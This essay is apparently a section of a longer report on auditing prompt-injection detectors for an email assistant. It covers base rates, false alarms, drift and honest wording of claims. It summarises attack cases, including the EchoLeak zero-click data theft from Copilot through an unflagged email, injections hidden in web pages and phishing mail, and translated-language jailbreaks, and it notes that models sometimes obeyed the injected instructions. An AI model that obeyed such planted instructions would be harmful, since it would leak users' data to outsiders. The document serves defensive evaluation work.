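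Proofpoint (2026), a security company, surveyed more than 1,400 security professionals in 12 countries. Only a third considered their organisations fully prepared to investigate an incident involving AI, and 52% were not fully confident that their controls would detect a compromised AI system. Proofpoint sells products for this problem, and the survey measures confidence, which may differ from how well the controls work.

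### What operators can measure well

False alarms are much easier to count because they all appear among the alerts. Almost every output is harmless, so the company knows roughly how many harmless outputs there were. Even if nobody reads the alerts, 1,010 alerts among 100,000 outputs mean that the FPR is at most about 1%. If reviewers confirm that 1,000 were false, one day's traffic gives an interval of 0.94% to 1.06%, compared with 0.65% to 1.5% from the audit. Near-duplicate outputs would widen the interval from traffic.

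If reviewers mistake five disguised injections a day for ordinary requests, the measured FPR hardly changes, but the measured precision falls by half. Seeing what happened after the alert may help reviewers avoid such mistakes. Microsoft (2025) shows alerts from Prompt Shields, its injection classifier, in the same console as other security alerts so that staff can connect related events.

Users provide further evidence if the assistant tells them it has withheld a message and lets them release it. A high release rate suggests many false alarms. Releases undercount false alarms when users don't bother to release harmless messages they don't need, and overcount them when users release injections that look like messages they want. Changes in the release rate are probably more informative than its level.

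### Drift after a change

A new tool, data format or language model can change a detector's performance after the audit. Production records reveal some of these changes quickly. Suppose the company adds a calendar tool that supplies 5% of all outputs, and the detector flags 20% of the tool's harmless records. Alerts would rise from about 1,000 a day to about 1,950. At the old rate, the daily count would vary by chance by only about 60 in either direction, so the company would see the problem on the first day.

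A fall in recall is much harder to see. If attackers adopt a new style and recall drops from 97% to 70%, the detector catches 7 injections a day instead of 9.7. That difference is too small to stand out from the normal variation in 1,000 alerts. Reviewers who label every alert might notice it after a few weeks, but they would see the same decline if fewer attacks were arriving.

Replacing the assistant's language model may leave the alert rate unchanged, even if the new model obeys missed injections more often. The detector can also change without any action by the company. Microsoft continually updates Prompt Shields to cover new techniques, so an audit of such a product describes the version tested. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection is not a problem developers can solve once and move on from.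 After each change, the company can rerun its planted emails and a fixed set of harmless outputs and compare the results item by item.

### How common injections are

The example mailbox's base rate of 10 injections in 100,000 outputs was a guess. The best measurement of a real base rate was made on web pages.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches, partly in groups and partly one by one. They rejected 57% of the matches because the text only discussed injection, as a tutorial or news article might. The rest were on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about eight in a million. An assistant that read 100,000 random web pages a day would encounter an average of 0.8 such pages daily.

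Few of these texts resemble the attacks an email company worries about. The table covers a larger collection of 15,387 injections, including some found through two services that scan internet servers. Some injections have more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by making it output random numbers | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keep AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
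| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the injections, and the 9,676 Common Crawl pages belong to only 285 sites, so one large site could noticeably change the rate by adding or removing a template.

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses disguised injections, most injections in other languages, and any that a site shows only to AI agents. The injections it finds are probably the easiest for a detector to recognise, so high recall on this collection would be weak evidence of high recall on real attacks in general.

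They also asked 13 language models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. None of the models had tools to act with, so the experiment measured only changes to the summaries.

Google searched several editions of Common Crawl for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the matches and then had people check the results. It found mostly pranks, attempts at search promotion and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. Few injections tried to steal data, and there was little sophistication. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no count or overall rate, so the rise is hard to interpret. An increase from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32% and could easily be chance.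 Google makes assistants that read the web, so it benefits from a finding of low sophistication, although it also expects attacks to increase.

#### Figures from email and company traffic

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes injections in real emails, found by the security vendor Barracuda, that were designed to manipulate both the recipient and an AI assistant. An ordinary phishing filter might stop some of these emails before they reach the assistant's own detector, so the base rate of injections at the detector depends on what earlier filters remove.

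*Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* (Touil, 2026) reports Microsoft's claim that Defender caught almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks, or about 350 a day. Calculating a base rate would also require the number of emails Defender screened and the number of injections it missed. The count could rise because Defender improved, even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Microsoft sells Defender, so it benefits from reporting a high count.

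Netskope, another security company, reports alerts from its customers' use of AI. Express Computer's *Downstream AI data violations more than double* gives 129 prompt injection and jailbreak attempts combined per 10,000 alerts. Other figures in the article allow a rough conversion to a rate per prompt. Of every 10,000 alerts, 924 were for an AI service returning data that the user was not allowed to see, and the average organisation had 31 of these a week. That implies about 335 alerts of all kinds per organisation per week, including about four for injections or jailbreaks. The average organisation sent 4,731 prompts a week, so there was about one such alert per 1,100 prompts. A detector with an FPR of 0.1% would raise about that many alerts even if nobody had attacked.

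### The EchoLeak flaw

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could obtain private data by sending the employee an email, even if the employee never opened it. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own account, reports that Microsoft's injection classifier did not flag the email. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* repeats this but relies on Aim's report, so it is not independent confirmation. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers.

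The flaw has no known victims. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected (*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, 2025), and Ravia writes that Aim knew of no affected customers. Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment included in the public vulnerability record (GCVE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025).

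Microsoft's statement is stronger than the other two, which report only a lack of evidence, but the version Goldman quotes does not explain how Microsoft checked. Customers would have had difficulty checking for themselves. The classifier had raised no alert, and Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that users could not trace what had happened. The flaw remained open for about five months after Aim found it.

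EchoLeak shows that a missed injection can matter, because one unflagged email was enough to start a theft of data from Copilot, a widely used product. The theft also required Copilot to follow the email's instructions and several other safeguards to fail. Microsoft says it designs its systems on the assumption that some injections will get through. After another researcher reported a different way of extracting data, Microsoft blocked it with a fixed rule.

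The incident can't show how often the classifier misses attacks. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying Copilot and were looking for an email that would work. They could have succeeded whether the classifier misses half of all injections or one in 10,000. Aim also sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, although Microsoft's critical rating supports its view that the flaw was serious.

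## How to state what an audit has shown

A company can rarely measure a detector's recall from its own records, so it relies on the maker's audit and on how the maker words the result. "97% detection, ready for production" combines a count on one test set with a judgement about a whole system. Getting from the count to the judgement requires several other claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

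### Six claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example audit |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flagged 970 of these 1,000 attacks and 20 of these 2,000 harmless texts | A record of each text with its label, score and verdict | Supported |
| It flags about 97% of attacks drawn the same way | Independent attacks (or an allowance for near-duplicates), no overlap with the training data, a threshold fixed beforehand | Supported if these conditions hold |
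| It flags a stated share of attacks from new sources | Tests on collections kept out of training, at the same threshold, with a result for each | Not tested |
| The assistant stays usable with the detector on | FPR and blocked tasks on the assistant's own tool outputs | Not tested |
| It resists a named adaptive attacker within a stated budget | An attack on this detector, with the attacker's access, number of attempts and definition of success | Not tested |
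| The assistant is safe | Trials of the whole assistant with the detector on and off, and records from its use | Not tested |

Claims further down the table are more useful to a buyer, but testing one can't replace testing another. A detector that does well on new sources may still fail against an adaptive attacker, as Fomin warns. An assistant that can only read mail may be safe enough even with a weak detector. Even the claim of safety holds only for the kinds of attacker that the testers tried or the records cover.

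The claim about adaptive attackers is the easiest to leave vague. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three language models. The attack's success rate depended heavily on how success was defined. It was 96.0% if any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% if a language model had to judge the reply a specific and convincing answer. Of the 50 replies they read, 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

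They recommend defining success explicitly, giving every attack the same number of attempts and checking the accuracy of whatever judges the replies. Their experiments concern jailbreaks, but the advice also suits injection tests. If a maker writes that its detector "resisted 500 attempts", the buyer needs to know whether an attempt counted as a success when the detector passed the text or only when the assistant forwarded a document.

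### Rewriting "97% detection, ready for production"

Suppose the example detector is version 2.3, runs at a threshold of 0.80 and trained on attacks from three public collections. The maker could then write the following, one clause at a time:

| Subject | Wording |
|---|---|
| Version and threshold | Version 2.3 of the detector, at a threshold of 0.80 that we chose on separate texts, |
| Result and interval | flagged 970 of 1,000 attacks (97%; 95% interval 95.7% to 97.9%, if the attacks are independent). |
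| Attack sources | The attacks came from the same three public collections as the training attacks. |
| Overlap checks | We removed exact copies of training texts but did not search for paraphrases. |
| False alarms | At the same threshold, it flagged 20 of 2,000 harmless texts (1%; 0.65% to 1.5%) from public web pages and chats. |
| Attacker | Nobody changed an attack in response to the detector. |
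| Not tested | We did not test attacks from other sources, an assistant's tool outputs, adaptive attackers or a complete assistant. |
| What voids the result | The figures no longer apply if anyone retrains the detector, moves the threshold or changes how the software splits or formats texts. |

"Ready for production" has gone, because none of the maker's tests bears on it directly.

Even a system's developers can have trouble naming its version and threshold, as Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş did with CASCADE. The released code contained four possible values for the threshold above which the system referred a text to a person: 0.36, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.49. The deployment files set it to 0.42, but traces in the recorded scores pointed to 0.36. They could not verify the threshold for blocking because the software had not saved the score it used for that decision.

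The documentation was also wrong about which parts of the system had run. An output guard was supposed to check the replies of connected software for passwords and similar secrets, but in the test it received the first 100 characters of the incoming text instead. With the language-model review off, the guard caused all 23 blocks of harmless texts, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. A maker should therefore base its description of the detector on the records of the test run, and save the score, threshold and verdict for every text.

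Figures can also change meaning between versions of a paper. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that an early version of another group's preprint listed 91.3%, 97.3% and 95.0% as false-positive rates, when they were the shares of harmless requests that the defence had let through. The group corrected the error, but anyone who copied the numbers from the early version would mistake the share of harmless requests allowed for the share blocked. In a different paper, the abstract reported a reduction in successful attacks of up to 94%, while the table gave average reductions of 37.2%, 47.5% and 51.3% for the three measures tested.

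The last clause needs care because a change may void one claim but not others. A new language model, for example, voids the results of any trial of the whole assistant but not a separate detector's recall or FPR. The maker can't foresee every change, so it should date the report and give the buyer any test texts it can share, so the buyer can rerun the tests.

### What a pass and a failure prove

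Passing an audit is weak evidence that a system is safe to deploy, because it supports that conclusion only if the four assumptions about test attacks, harmless traffic, adaptation and missed injections all hold. Failing one is usually strong evidence against the detector, because it depends on fewer assumptions. If the detector misses 400 of 1,000 correctly labelled attacks that anyone could put in an email, an attacker can send those 400.

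Some invented figures show how this works. Half of the detectors on sale would do well in the company's assistant, and the company doesn't know which. An ordinary audit passes 95% of the good detectors, but also 60% of the bad ones because they trained on similar attacks. By Bayes' rule,

P(good | pass) = 0.5 × 0.95 / ( 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 ) = 61%

A pass raises the chance that the detector is good from 50% to 61%, and a failure lowers it to 11%. This asymmetry depends on good detectors rarely failing, which may not be true if the benchmark is harder than real traffic:

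| Audit | Good detectors that pass | Bad detectors that pass | Chance of a good detector after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Harder than real traffic | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

A pass on the harder audit is more informative than a fail. A company that rejected every detector that failed this audit would reject half of the good ones.

Something like this could have happened to Wolf Defender in Liu's replay. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 3.5% of the attacks in BIPIA, yet it was among the best detectors on both agents. PIGuard caught nearly all of the BIPIA attacks, so BIPIA isn't harder for every detector. BIPIA contains different attacks in different documents, and Wolf Defender's failure there is strong evidence only that it misses those attacks.

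A missed attack counts against the detector if the assistant could do harm by obeying it, even if nobody has sent one like it yet, because attackers choose what they send. People who write harmless emails aren't trying to set off the detector, so a high false-positive rate on harmless texts that a tester wrote to resemble attacks matters only to the extent that similar texts arrive in the mailbox.

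A detector can also fail because of how the tester ran it. The documented method for running Prismor, one of the fifteen detectors Liu tested, cuts the whole prompt at 512 tokens, which on long inputs removes the marker that opens the model's answer. Liu shortened only the text being checked and kept the marker. A tester who followed the documentation would have run long inputs without the marker, but so would a customer who followed it.

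Reading a few of a detector's apparent errors takes little time and can reveal wrong labels in the test data. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş randomly sampled eight of the 143 texts labelled harmless that CASCADE's pipeline flagged but its rule engine alone did not. Four were ordinary requests, such as how to repair a cracked pipe. One explicitly asked for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, so its label was wrong and the detector was right to flag it. Eight texts are too few to estimate how many labels are wrong.

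### Published guidance

Two catalogues of mistakes in security research cover much of what can go wrong in the first two claims. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), by Arp, Quiring and colleagues, lists ten pitfalls that can lead researchers to overestimate how well a security system works. They include unrepresentative samples, inaccurate labels, unsuitable baselines and data snooping, which means using information in development that would not be available in practice. Another is spurious correlation, such as the wrappers that gave away the labels in CASCADE's corpus.

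In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 language-model papers from leading security and software engineering conferences and found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper. Publication at a good conference therefore does not guarantee that an evaluation is sound. Their advice includes giving exact model identifiers, testing for leaked data, checking labels written by a language model and using a suitable input length. Input length matters for detectors that cut off long emails. They do not intend the guidelines as a fixed checklist.

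Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş offer a ten-item checklist drawn from their own audit. Its items include the share of texts referred to a person, separate results for each kind of source, and a baseline that uses only the wrappers. The checklist also covers whether the detector's verdict depends on earlier inputs, and how and on which data its maker chose the threshold. None of the items needs a new experiment, so the list is easy to follow. But a maker could complete all ten without testing the detector on an unseen source, against an adaptive attacker, or in a working agent.

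Liu's four rules for choosing a detector come closer to deployment:

- Measure false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs and count the tasks they would block.
- Compare recall at a fixed low FPR.
- Check whether the detector trained on the benchmark or on data made in the same way.
- Prefer a detector that trained on inputs like those it will screen.

Good evidence supports the first three, while the last is reasonable but unproven. Liu also recommends using a detector alongside defences that restrict what the agent can do.

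Government guidance is more general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft released for comment in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and accepts that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective of an evaluation. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft's recommendations include estimating uncertainty, qualifying claims and avoiding overgeneralisation. All three would improve a claim such as "97% detection, ready for production".

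In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network concerned with AI measurement, published a best-practice document that excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't help a maker word a claim about adaptive attackers. NIST followed with another draft in August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes that draft as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own tests instead of relying on generic ones. This approach suits the email company because its tool outputs differ from everyone else's.

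These government and network documents were written about AI evaluation in general, not as standards for injection detectors. A maker that follows them has used sound methods, but it can't cite them to show what recall, at what FPR, a detector needs for production.

### The Workado case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, has acted on a similar claim about another kind of detector. Workado sold a tool that classified text as human-written or AI-generated. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the company claimed the tool was over 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that the tool's model was trained to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers submitted marketing text. The tool was around 53% accurate on non-academic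 text.

The FTC also alleged in its complaint that Workado had not built or trained the model, which was publicly available online. Many companies that sell an injection filter could likewise be relying on a downloaded detector and its developers' accuracy figure. They would need to test the detector themselves on the kind of text their customers screen.

Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. Under the order, Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, and the proposed order also required it to describe the evidence on its product pages within a day of making a claim. Each violation of a final order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, according to the FTC.

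The mistake described in the complaint resembles the one in "97% detection, ready for production". In both, a figure that might have been correct for one source of text became a claim about all sources. The 53% figure is also incomplete. In its analysis, the FTC describes it as accuracy on AI-generated text, which would make it recall, but gives no FPR. An FTC official said the tool did no better than a coin toss. That would be true if the tool also flagged about half of human-written text, but 53% recall at a 1% FPR would be far better than chance. In its press release, the FTC describes the same figure as accuracy on general-purpose content, which could include both kinds of text.

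The order binds only Workado and covers detectors of AI-generated content, so it sets no rule for injection detectors. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says the standards of evidence for claims about AI performance are still developing. The firm expects those standards to require information about how a model was trained and tested. A maker that kept the records behind the rewritten conclusion would already have that information.

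### Objections and a minimum report

A single recall figure is a poor way to choose a product, since recall on BIPIA did not predict recall on AgentDojo in Liu's replay. Makers can object that buyers need one number, because a purchasing team comparing eight products won't study eight long reports, and a maker that publishes a careful paragraph may lose the sale to rivals that print "99%". A buyer who wants one number for a ranking would do better to run the candidates on its own tool outputs with planted attacks and compare recall at the same FPR.

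Readers probably skip heavy caveats, especially at the end of a document. Putting the most important limits in the same sentence as the number keeps them together when someone copies it onto a slide. For the example audit, a sentence short enough for a product page could be: "Flags 97% of attacks from familiar sources and 1% of harmless public text; not tested in an agent or against adaptive attackers."

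A more serious objection is that few small teams have the resources for adaptive testing on the scale of the competition or the automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran. They may not need that scale, since the search typically had its first success within 50 queries, although a person who can't see the detector's scores might take longer. If a day of attempts finds a way past the detector, the maker has a weakness to fix; otherwise, the maker can report how much testing was done and claim nothing beyond it.

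A small team can cover all six claims by testing fewer attacks from familiar sources and using the time elsewhere:

| Part of the report | Smallest useful version | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version, threshold, treatment of long texts and of referrals | Which product the figures describe |
| Familiar sources | 300 attacks, after a search for copies of training texts | 97% recall would have an interval of 94.4% to 98.4% |
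| New source | 100 attacks from a collection kept out of training | If it flags 70, recall there is about 60% to 78% |
| The assistant's traffic | 4,000 tool outputs spread over a week, with blocked tasks counted | An FPR of 1% would have an interval of 0.7% to 1.4% |
| Adaptive attacker | One person for one day, with access and attempts recorded | A way through, or none within that budget |
| Whole assistant | 50 planted injections, with the detector on and off | No successes in 50 would still allow a rate of up to about 6% |
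| Limits | Untested claims and the changes that void the result | When to test again |

The three fixed sets contain 450 attacks, fewer than half the number in the example audit. Cutting the familiar attacks from 1,000 to 300 widens the interval by less than two points, which is small when recall on a new source could be 27 points lower. At a 1% FPR, the 4,000 tool outputs would produce about 40 alerts, which one person could read in under an hour. The intervals assume that the texts are independent.

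The week's traffic can also be used to measure speed. With its language-model review on, CASCADE processed 1.20 texts per second on a laptop, one at a time. The example mailbox receives an average of 1.16 per second, so the same set-up would fall behind whenever the rate rose above 1.20.

A maker usually has no access to a buyer's mailbox, so the two have to share the work. The maker can test the detector on familiar and new sources and run the day of adaptive attacks. The buyer can measure false alarms and plant injections in a test account before turning the detector on for everyone. Until the buyer has done so, the maker should mark those two rows of its report "not tested".
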